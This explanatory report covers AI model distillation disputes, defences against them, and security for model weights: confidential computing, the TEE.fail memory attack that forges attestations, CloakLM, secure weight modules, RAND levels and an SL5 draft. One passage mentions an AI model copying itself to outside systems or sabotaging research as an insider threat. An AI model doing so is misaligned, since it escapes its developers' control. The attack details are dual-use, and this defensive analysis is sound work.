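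In a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its own models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
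| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

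On 8 September, the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cyber defence agency) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

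The NSA, CISA and FBI mostly list which models each company used and for what, so outsiders can't check the claims. Some details are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to help train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is an open-weight model. "Critical core" also seems strong for DeepSeek if Anthropic counted only 150,000 exchanges, although the agencies covered more American models and a longer period.

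China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that in an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

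A Moonshot employee had already mocked the claim that Kimi K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5. In a post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), he wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, leaving about two weeks to train a frontier model. However, Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a model from scratch, but it could be enough to fine-tune one that was nearly finished.

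OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said that a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning began on 1 July and grew to more than 15,000 users before OpenAI shut it down on 28 July. Nobody had broken into its systems. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same campaign. The activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so much of it probably came too late to influence that model.

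Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, outsiders can check it for traces of distillation. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* reports that one group of researchers found K3 gives unusually high probabilities to Claude's reasoning compared with other open models. This finding is evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's text, but it can't show how Moonshot obtained that text. Some could have come from public collections or from web pages that people wrote with Claude's help.

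### What the defences cost honest users

Providers can check more carefully who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most. Among honest customers, students and small companies are the most likely to struggle with the extra paperwork.

Providers can also look for the warning signs in the US advisory, which include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But an honest company that leaves an AI agent working overnight could trigger some of these. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts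 but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so blocking every flagged account would mostly block honest customers.

Stricter limits on each account would not help much either. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 suspicious requests over the two busiest days, or at most about four each on average. A limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless. Providers have to detect when many accounts belong to the same operation, and the US agencies want them to compare activity across companies and cloud services. More companies would then examine how honest customers use AI.

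Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer, perhaps with a summary. This makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its conclusion, and the campaign against OpenAI showed that the protection is incomplete. TecnoAndroid describes a September 2026 study in which researchers could still obtain hidden reasoning from newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, through third-party services.

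The agencies' most aggressive suggestion is to give suspected distillers worse training data without telling them. Help Net Security lists several ways to do this, such as limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, or quietly switching the customer to a weaker model. An honest customer flagged by mistake would pay for one model and get another without knowing it. Researchers who test models are especially at risk because they also send large numbers of similar questions, and silent changes could spoil their results.

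Identity checks are easier for a military system such as GenAI.mil, whose operator knows its users. They would protect a model that only the military can use, but they do little for a commercial model that the public can also query through an ordinary account.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a heist. The AI experts quoted by Shen disagreed, saying that nobody had produced good evidence and that a model's output is not under copyright anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful. *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that he threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft".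 His wording implies that some distillation does not cross that line.

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms bar access from China. China's Commerce Ministry considers such restrictions unfair. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a developer that bought a collection of answers from a reseller might not have broken any contract itself.

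A theft claim would probably have to rest on trade-secret law. In the US, that law allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so using false accounts to collect a model's answers may matter more than training another model on them. Hidden reasoning is also more likely to qualify as a secret than answers the provider sends to every customer who asks.

American developers distil one another's models too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. The practice is common enough that Microsoft AI (2026) states in a technical report that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models".

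The accusers also trained their models on other people's work. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include copyrighted works. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material can be fair use, an exception in US copyright law, while authors and publishers are challenging this in court. The two situations differ legally, because the complaint against Moonshot concerns coordinated accounts and broken terms of service. But a company that believes it may train its model on a novel without the author's permission can't easily object to training on text in general, so it has to object to how the other company got the text.

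So far the United States has taken stronger action against the theft of documents than against distillation. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities under a trade-secret law it had never used against Chinese entities before, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The five apparently include the company of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A week after the sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry published draft rules that would let it restrict trade and investment by foreign entities that infringe Chinese trade secrets.

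## Can weights be protected while a model is running?

A chip has to decrypt weights before it can use them, so a running model keeps an unencrypted copy in memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that on an ordinary server this copy is exposed to anyone with enough control of the operating system, some other customers of the same machine, and people with physical access to the hardware.

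In principle, a computer can do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, a technique called homomorphic encryption. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes it as too immature for models of this size.

In confidential computing, the readable copy of the weights exists only inside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, keeps even the operating system out, and turns off the debugging tools that could show what is happening inside.

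### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose an AI company installs a closed model on an air force's servers. The company doesn't want the air force's administrators to copy the weights, and the air force doesn't want the company to read its questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that could satisfy both.

The company first encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key management service, which controls who may use it. The company can then keep the encrypted file on ordinary storage. Security at this stage depends mainly on the company removing every readable copy, because a thief who took one left on a training server could bypass all the later protections.

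Someone then has to build the program that will run inside the enclave. It must load the model, answer questions, and do nothing else with the weights. Both sides should inspect the source code, but whoever compiles it could still add code that leaks data. To rule this out, each side can compile the program separately and check that the results are identical. They still have to trust the tools and libraries they build it with. A talk at a 2016 security conference showed that one set of tools for building enclave programs was downloaded over an unprotected connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

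When the air force's server starts the program, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The hardware then signs the fingerprint with a key that originates with the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed proof called an attestation. The accelerator produces its own attestation. The company has to trust that the chipmakers' designs are sound and that nobody has obtained a signing key. It may also depend on the chipmakers to check the signatures. For example, Fortanix, which sells software for this purpose, uses services from companies such as AMD and Intel for the processor and from NVIDIA for the accelerator.

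The enclave sends the key service its attestation and a temporary public key. If the fingerprint in the attestation matches the approved program, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt this message, so it can cross the air force's network but can't be decrypted there.

The weak point is whoever administers the key service. An attacker who took over the company's cloud administrator account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. The company could instead run the service on its own hardware, or inside the enclave so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require running the service inside the enclave. They also suggest keeping it offline for especially risky models, except when a server needs to load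 the weights.

Finally, the enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them to send to the accelerator, which decrypts them for use. The company has to trust the approved program to keep them there. Attestation identifies a program but can't show that it is free of mistakes, so an approved program with a security flaw would still pass. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes flawed inference code from its guarantees, along with dishonest key-service administrators, side channels and physical attacks. The air force could still switch the machine off.

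Companies already sell systems of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, use confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' premises. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda, mentions joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the security measures they considered.

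### How much does it slow a model down?

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators.

| Workload | Performance cost |
|---|---:|
| Inference on one accelerator, with adapted software | under 1% |
| Inference on four accelerators, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight accelerators, well configured | about 3% |
| Inference with unadapted software or unfavourable settings | 30–40% |
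| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

Protection slowed communication but not arithmetic. Each command from the processor to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test, producing each token took about 181 commands. Protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the processor sent these commands one at a time, but only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds when it sent them as a single recorded package. Traffic between accelerators also has to be encrypted. The resulting delay is harder to avoid and explains why protection slows training more.

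A large operator whose service needs 1,000 accelerators would need about 30 more if it lost 3% of its throughput, but over 500 more if it lost 35%.

Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, so independent repeats of their measurements would be useful. *πCreds* (2026), an academic paper on another use of enclaves, also reports that many language-model workloads slow down very little. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier studies that found an overhead of 10–20%.

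The test also covered only one server. Its eight accelerators have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, slightly too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. The largest models must therefore be spread over several such servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of protecting the traffic between servers. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's protection currently covers at most one rack of its Vera Rubin accelerators. The network between racks needs separate encryption.

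### Attacks with a soldering iron

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights from an administrator who controls all the software on a machine. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed that it can fail if the attacker can also open the machine's case.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes a device that fits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A dishonest operator already has that control as well as physical access, whereas a burglar would have to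 hack the server as well as reach it.

The attack exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone watching the memory can't read the data but can see when it repeats. Codebreakers have long exploited the same weakness in ciphers that always turn a common word into the same group of letters. The team worked out secret keys from the repetitions in memory.

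On a fully updated Intel machine, the team obtained a key used to produce attestations. With it, they could produce valid-looking attestations for programs that had no protection. They could also present an attestation from someone else's NVIDIA accelerator as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine.

In the air force example, an attacker with a forged attestation could get the decryption key from the company's key service, which would accept the attestation as genuine. The key would unlock the encrypted file, so the attacker would not need to collect terabytes of weights from the memory module. The team didn't try this on a developer's weights, but they ran an unprotected language-model application that still passed NVIDIA's check.

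Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. They work only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5 and therefore on the latest protected servers, as SecurityWeek explains.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Both exclude this type of attack from their guarantees because they expect server processors to be in data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Performance is another reason. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which hid repetitions, but they supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with up to a terabyte in the server version. Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption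 on existing processors with an update.

The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a trusted cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious gap for a developer who doesn't trust the owner of the building. The key service can narrow the gap by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks, and an armed force that keeps a list of its own servers could probably do the same. The developer would then rely on guards and locks as well as on the chip.

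### Scrambling the weights in memory

An attacker might also target the accelerator's own memory, where the weights are probably unencrypted. Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's protection controls who may read this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every step would be too slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the data in an accelerator's private memory as unencrypted, though Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there. This memory comes in the same package as the chip, so it would be harder to tap than a module in a slot.

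CloakLM, software developed by Jain and colleagues, is meant to make stolen memory contents hard to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order in large unbroken blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pages. It tracks where each page went so that the model can still run. CloakLM also fills the connection between processor and accelerator with dummy traffic to slow copying.

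The team tested CloakLM against two published attacks. In the first, the attacker copies an accelerator's memory and tries to reconstruct the model from it. The team reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 memory pages, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways.

In the second attack, an attacker eavesdrops on the connection between the processor and the accelerator. The team simulated this in software because they lacked the special hardware. The accuracy of the attacker's copy of a small image classifier fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than chance.

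CloakLM slowed loading by about 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Reshuffling did not measurably slow answers as long as it happened no more than once every 1,500 steps.

These results don't show that CloakLM would stop a determined attacker. The memory still contains every weight, and an attacker who knows the model's architecture might use statistical patterns in the weights to match neighbouring pages instead of trying every possible arrangement. The team did not test this. The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would deter few attackers. The largest model tested had only 30 billion weights.

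CloakLM also assumes that the attacker does not control the server that runs the model. Someone who did could look up where each page was, so CloakLM would do little against the administrators in the air force example. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to confidential computing and describe their aim as making attacks harder.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing these components with a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. The device would receive questions and return answers, but it would have no command for copying the weights.

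Banks and governments already keep encryption keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. Those contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full AI accelerator. The proposed chip could perform only the operations needed for inference and would have no operating system. Its memory would have one section for the weights, which could be written only once, and another for questions, answers and intermediate results. Fixed wiring would keep the weights from moving into the second section. A separate monitor would watch for irregular operations, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

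The device has so few functions that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it can't leak its weights in certain ways. Such a proof would be impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Nobody has built such a module. Leading firms estimate that developing casings that could resist attacks by a state would take 18 months to four years, and *AI Security Priorities* expects the complete device to be several years away. The paper suggests a target of less than 10% performance loss. A model as large as Kimi K3 would probably need many modules, with protected connections between them.

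Even a perfect module would have to give answers, and customers could still use those answers for distillation. The owner would also need a secure way to install updates, since an attacker who could approve a false update might undo the protection. A state could also try to tamper with the chip during design or manufacture.

### Side channels

All of these measures can leak information indirectly, through side channels. Jain and colleagues list attacks that use a chip's power consumption, delays on shared connections, and data the previous program left in memory. Timing attacks usually reveal only general features of a model, such as its size or architecture. But the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory, so side channels may reveal more than keys.

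Designers can remove some of these signals. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's accelerators restrict precise timers and disable tools that record what the chip is doing, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model is slow.

### Which attackers could each measure stop?

Nobody has tested these measures against real state operations, so the table below is a judgement based on what each attack requires. It uses RAND's attacker grades, which run from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

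| Measure | Could plausibly stop | Would probably not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored and transmitted weights only | OC1 and OC2 attackers who copy a disk or backup | Anyone who controls the running server |
| Confidential computing in a guarded building | Most OC1 to OC3 attacks over a network; administrators who can't touch the hardware | OC4 or OC5 operations that combine software flaws, insiders and physical access |
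| Confidential computing in a building the attacker controls | Curious staff without special skills | A capable hardware specialist, from about OC2 |
| CloakLM | Attackers up to OC3 who reuse published memory attacks | Anyone who controls the server; probably OC4 and OC5 |
| Secure weight module, if someone builds one | OC4 and perhaps OC5 attempts to extract the weights | Distillation; a state that has tampered with the chip |

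The server's location matters a lot because TEE.fail is so cheap. Its parts would fit into the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, so attackers may find it harder to get into a guarded building than to pay for the attack. TEE.fail is a particular problem for military equipment that an enemy could capture, which a later section covers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, but only if the hardware includes protection against physical attacks. The server processors that TEE.fail broke do not meet that condition.

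A classified site can make up for some of this with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices. If Los Alamos ran OpenAI's o3 inside an enclave, its guards could keep outsiders away from the machines, and the enclave could keep individual administrators from copying the weights. OpenAI would still have to trust the laboratory itself, which controls the building and the servers.

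## What security would hold against a state, and how near are AI developers to it?

Protected hardware does not secure a forgotten copy on another server or stop an engineer who takes a bribe. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, combine measures against software attacks, insiders, burglars and compromised suppliers. Each level should withstand the grade of attacker with the same number. A developer therefore needs SL4 against most operations by leading states, and SL5 against the few operations those states care about most.

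### What each level adds

RAND used its experts' scores for each kind of attack to decide which level a measure belongs to. If the experts thought states could carry out an attack but criminals could not, the defence against it first appears at SL4. RAND then revised the lists of measures in several rounds of discussion. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
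|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | Two-step login, regular updates, commercial security products | – |
| SL2 | Weights on a limited number of monitored systems, guarded data centres, outside reviews | – |
| SL3 | Narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, a security team with experience of intelligence agencies | 4 |
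| SL5 | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information | 8 |

At SL1, RAND advises companies to buy security products rather than build them, because a company that invests so little in security would probably introduce more flaws than it fixed by building its own. SL2 mostly consists of applying ordinary security measures thoroughly, such as keeping encryption keys in a dedicated system and using physical security keys for sensitive work. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

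SL3 covers insiders. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model might submit the job to a small, heavily checked program and get the results back without handling the model's weights. The developer also has to assume that an attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day or an employee's help. It places decoys on its network to catch intruders, and it gives an elite outside team its designs and source code and has them try to break in. SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote for contractors that handle controlled unclassified information.

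At SL4, software alone no longer counts as protection at the most critical points, because an attacker may have dozens of zero-days. Hardware must limit the output and control every outside connection. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself and regularly try to steal the company's own weights. The company must also vet its investors, occasionally test its employees' integrity, and let the security team refuse compromises that other departments want.

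Under SL5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. Even people with permission cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. Encryption keys cannot be recovered, so losing a key means losing the copy it protects. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection.

The number of layers matters only if they fail independently. If an attacker has a probability q of getting through each of n layers, and a probability s of finding something that defeats all of them at once, the chance of success is

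s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

Suppose the attacker's chance of beating any one layer, q, is 30%. With no shared weakness, the attacker beats two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time, and eight layers about once in 15,000 attempts. If the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer, s, is 2%, those figures rise to 10.8%, 2.8% and 2.0%, so the last four layers add very little.

Weaknesses shared by several defences are easy to overlook. Most servers have a small management chip that lets administrators restart and update them remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this chip works independently of the operating system and can change the low-level software that starts the machine. An attacker who controlled it might bypass several software defences at once. An administrator who manages every layer of defence would pose a similar risk.

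### Would SL5 be enough?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think that products then on sale and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND left out measures that would need new scientific research, but developers or their suppliers would still have had to build much of the equipment for the measures it included.

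It also defines its highest level, SL5, more tentatively than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers their level covers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about much more basic questions on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures that would most disrupt research and collaboration were the most controversial.

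Public evidence can't settle this dispute, because states keep both their successes and their failures secret. What to do first depends less on who is right, because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that well-run basic infrastructure is important. It lets a security team see what is happening and add stricter measures later. They also agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before spending heavily on the next, but a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years has to start the slowest work early.

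### The first draft of an SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) covers the slowest work. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and former government officials, published it. The acknowledgements include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, although contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

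The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Some measures, such as a shielded building or a new security feature in an AI chip, take years to develop. According to the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if nothing changes.

The SL5 draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the draft fills some of them. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands. The draft applies it to operations on the most sensitive weights and requires at least one approver to hold the company's highest internal clearance.

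Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. The network could link several sites, but the weights would be in "weight enclaves", small, separate parts of the network that each fit inside one building. Only tested and digitally signed programs could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and try out code there interactively. An AI agent doing research could run its experiments on the wider air-gapped network, where the rules are looser.

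Each weight enclave would have a physical limit on outgoing data, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. At the 4 gigabytes a day used as an example earlier, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 390 days to leave by cable, while a guarded van might deliver it in a few hours. The limit could rule out spreading one training run over several sites. The Task Force speculates that some kinds of training might need only one exchange a day. It also asks whether strong encryption could make long-distance links safe enough. For links between other parts of the network, it requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one flawed product does not expose the traffic.

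The buildings would follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle compartmented secrets. They would have shielding to block radio signals, no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Staff would enter through a small space between two locked doors, to stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and everyone else, including repair technicians, would need an escort.

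Personnel security is the least certain part of the draft. A company can interview applicants and their references and monitor what employees do at work. The Task Force divides staff into five levels, with more checks at each higher level, but describes this as an approximation of government clearance. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state, or whether developers need government help through classified contracts or new laws.

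The company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve the buildings. That makes the standard easier to adopt, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's claim to have met it.

Unlike RAND's 2024 benchmarks, the draft also aims to protect models from tampering and keep them available. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against spies would also work against such a model, though version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that threat. There is also no reliable way to recognise malicious training data, which the Task Force calls an unsolved research problem.

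SL5 may be less of a burden on a developer that makes most of its money from using AI internally, because the public doesn't need access to its best models. The Task Force expects that once AI can do most AI research, the models a company uses for its own work will be worth more than its public service. The company could then isolate its best model and sell access to a weaker one.

### The US government's standards

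The US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has begun work on them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment, while a parallel effort covers buildings, power and cooling, staff and suppliers. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log users' questions and the model's answers, check every user, device and program continuously, and require human approval before critical steps such as putting a new model into service. They note that some high-security sites can also limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data. The recommendations in their draft are basic and meant as groundwork for later guidelines. They do not say which measures would stop a criminal gang and which would stop a state, and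 they acknowledge that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centres.

Several groups are now trying to supply security standards for AI developers. The programme for a workshop that NIST (2026) held on 22 and 23 July lists a talk by Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", as well as talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's SL5 work, including its adaptation of ICD 705. If the three projects are compatible, a developer could follow one path from criminal-proof to state-resistant security, but otherwise developers may choose whichever standard is easiest to meet.

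### What developers promise, and what outsiders think of them

Several leading developers have promised, in published frameworks, to strengthen security as their models become more capable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found notable differences in how companies assess a model's abilities, when they tighten security and which measures they then use. Between them, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six sets of standards and guidance, including NIST SP 800-53 and RAND's levels. Mitch and colleagues noted that these promises were not legally binding.

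Anthropic introduced its egress limits and other controls for Claude Opus 4 to meet its own ASL-3 standard, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 does not cover insiders with access to the weights, so a company could meet it fully and still fall short of SL3.

Google strengthened its security after finding that a Gemini 2.5 model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks, according to Mitch and colleagues. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but RAND wrote in 2024 that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans.

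In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears about catastrophic risks from AI "preposterously ridiculous". A company that shared that view would have less reason to pay for SL4, though his opinion was not Meta's security policy. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published Kimi K3's weights, so it could promise to protect only its unreleased models, research methods and customers' data.

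Outsiders think that developers have a long way to go. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a policy paper from July 2025, states that no company met SL3. RAND was more positive about the lower levels, writing in its 2026 report on research insights that most frontier developers might already be using measures close to those it recommends for those levels. Neither assessment is an audit, and developers do not publish enough for outsiders to conduct one.

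The best guess from this evidence is that leading developers were at about SL2 in mid-2025, with some measures from higher levels, such as Anthropic's egress limits, which resemble an SL4 measure. But the levels are cumulative, so an advanced measure doesn't raise a company's level if it hasn't met the requirements of the lower ones. Some companies may have reached SL3 since then, but that would still be two levels below what RAND thinks is necessary against a state's top-priority operations.

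### Why a company might spend too little

Strong security slows research. Under the SL5 draft, an engineer who fixes a mistake in a program that handles the weights can't use the new version until it has passed its tests and been signed. A visiting specialist needs an escort, and a large data transfer between sites has to go by road.

The number of people with access is a good example of the trade-off. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning against the company. With N people, the chance that at least one does so is

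1 − 0.999ᴺ

That is 63% for 1,000 people and 3% for 30. But if 970 researchers lose their access, many will work more slowly or depend on colleagues. RAND thinks narrow interfaces can greatly reduce these problems.

A developer also bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a security programme costs $400 million and reduces the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If the developer would lose $2 billion from a theft, the programme saves the developer an average of $300 million (0.15 × $2 billion), which is less than the programme costs. If the theft would also do $8 billion of damage to other people, the programme saves society an average of $1.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but companies that protect only their own interests will spend too little whenever much of the damage falls on others.

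Competition makes this worse. Mitch and colleagues argue that a developer may avoid expensive security if it believes its rivals are doing the same, because it doesn't want to fall behind. They cite former employees of leading developers who said their companies were lax about safety and security because they didn't want to slow progress. A common standard could help, because each company would know that its competitors faced the same costs.

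### Should governments help?

There is a reasonable case for not imposing security rules on developers. They want to protect valuable products, and many have the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and slow the large ones, which might help competitors in countries without such rules. Mitch and colleagues also point out that nobody has much experience of how a security failure at an AI company could harm society, whereas nuclear regulators know what a damaged reactor can do.

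These arguments are stronger against detailed regulation than against government help. Governments have things that companies can't easily buy, such as intelligence about foreign hackers, teams that can imitate a state's attack, and records for checking job applicants. RAND thinks developers will probably need help from the national security community to implement all of SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* takes a similar view of SL4 and SL5. It proposes first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights, then making the rules stricter as models become more capable.

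Government help also has drawbacks for the developer. Officials who test its defences learn where the weaknesses are, and a government that vets the developer's staff gains influence over who works there. Customers abroad might trust a model less if an intelligence agency from the developer's country had helped secure it.

Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements. The ratings are their own judgements.

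| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required and enforced by law | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

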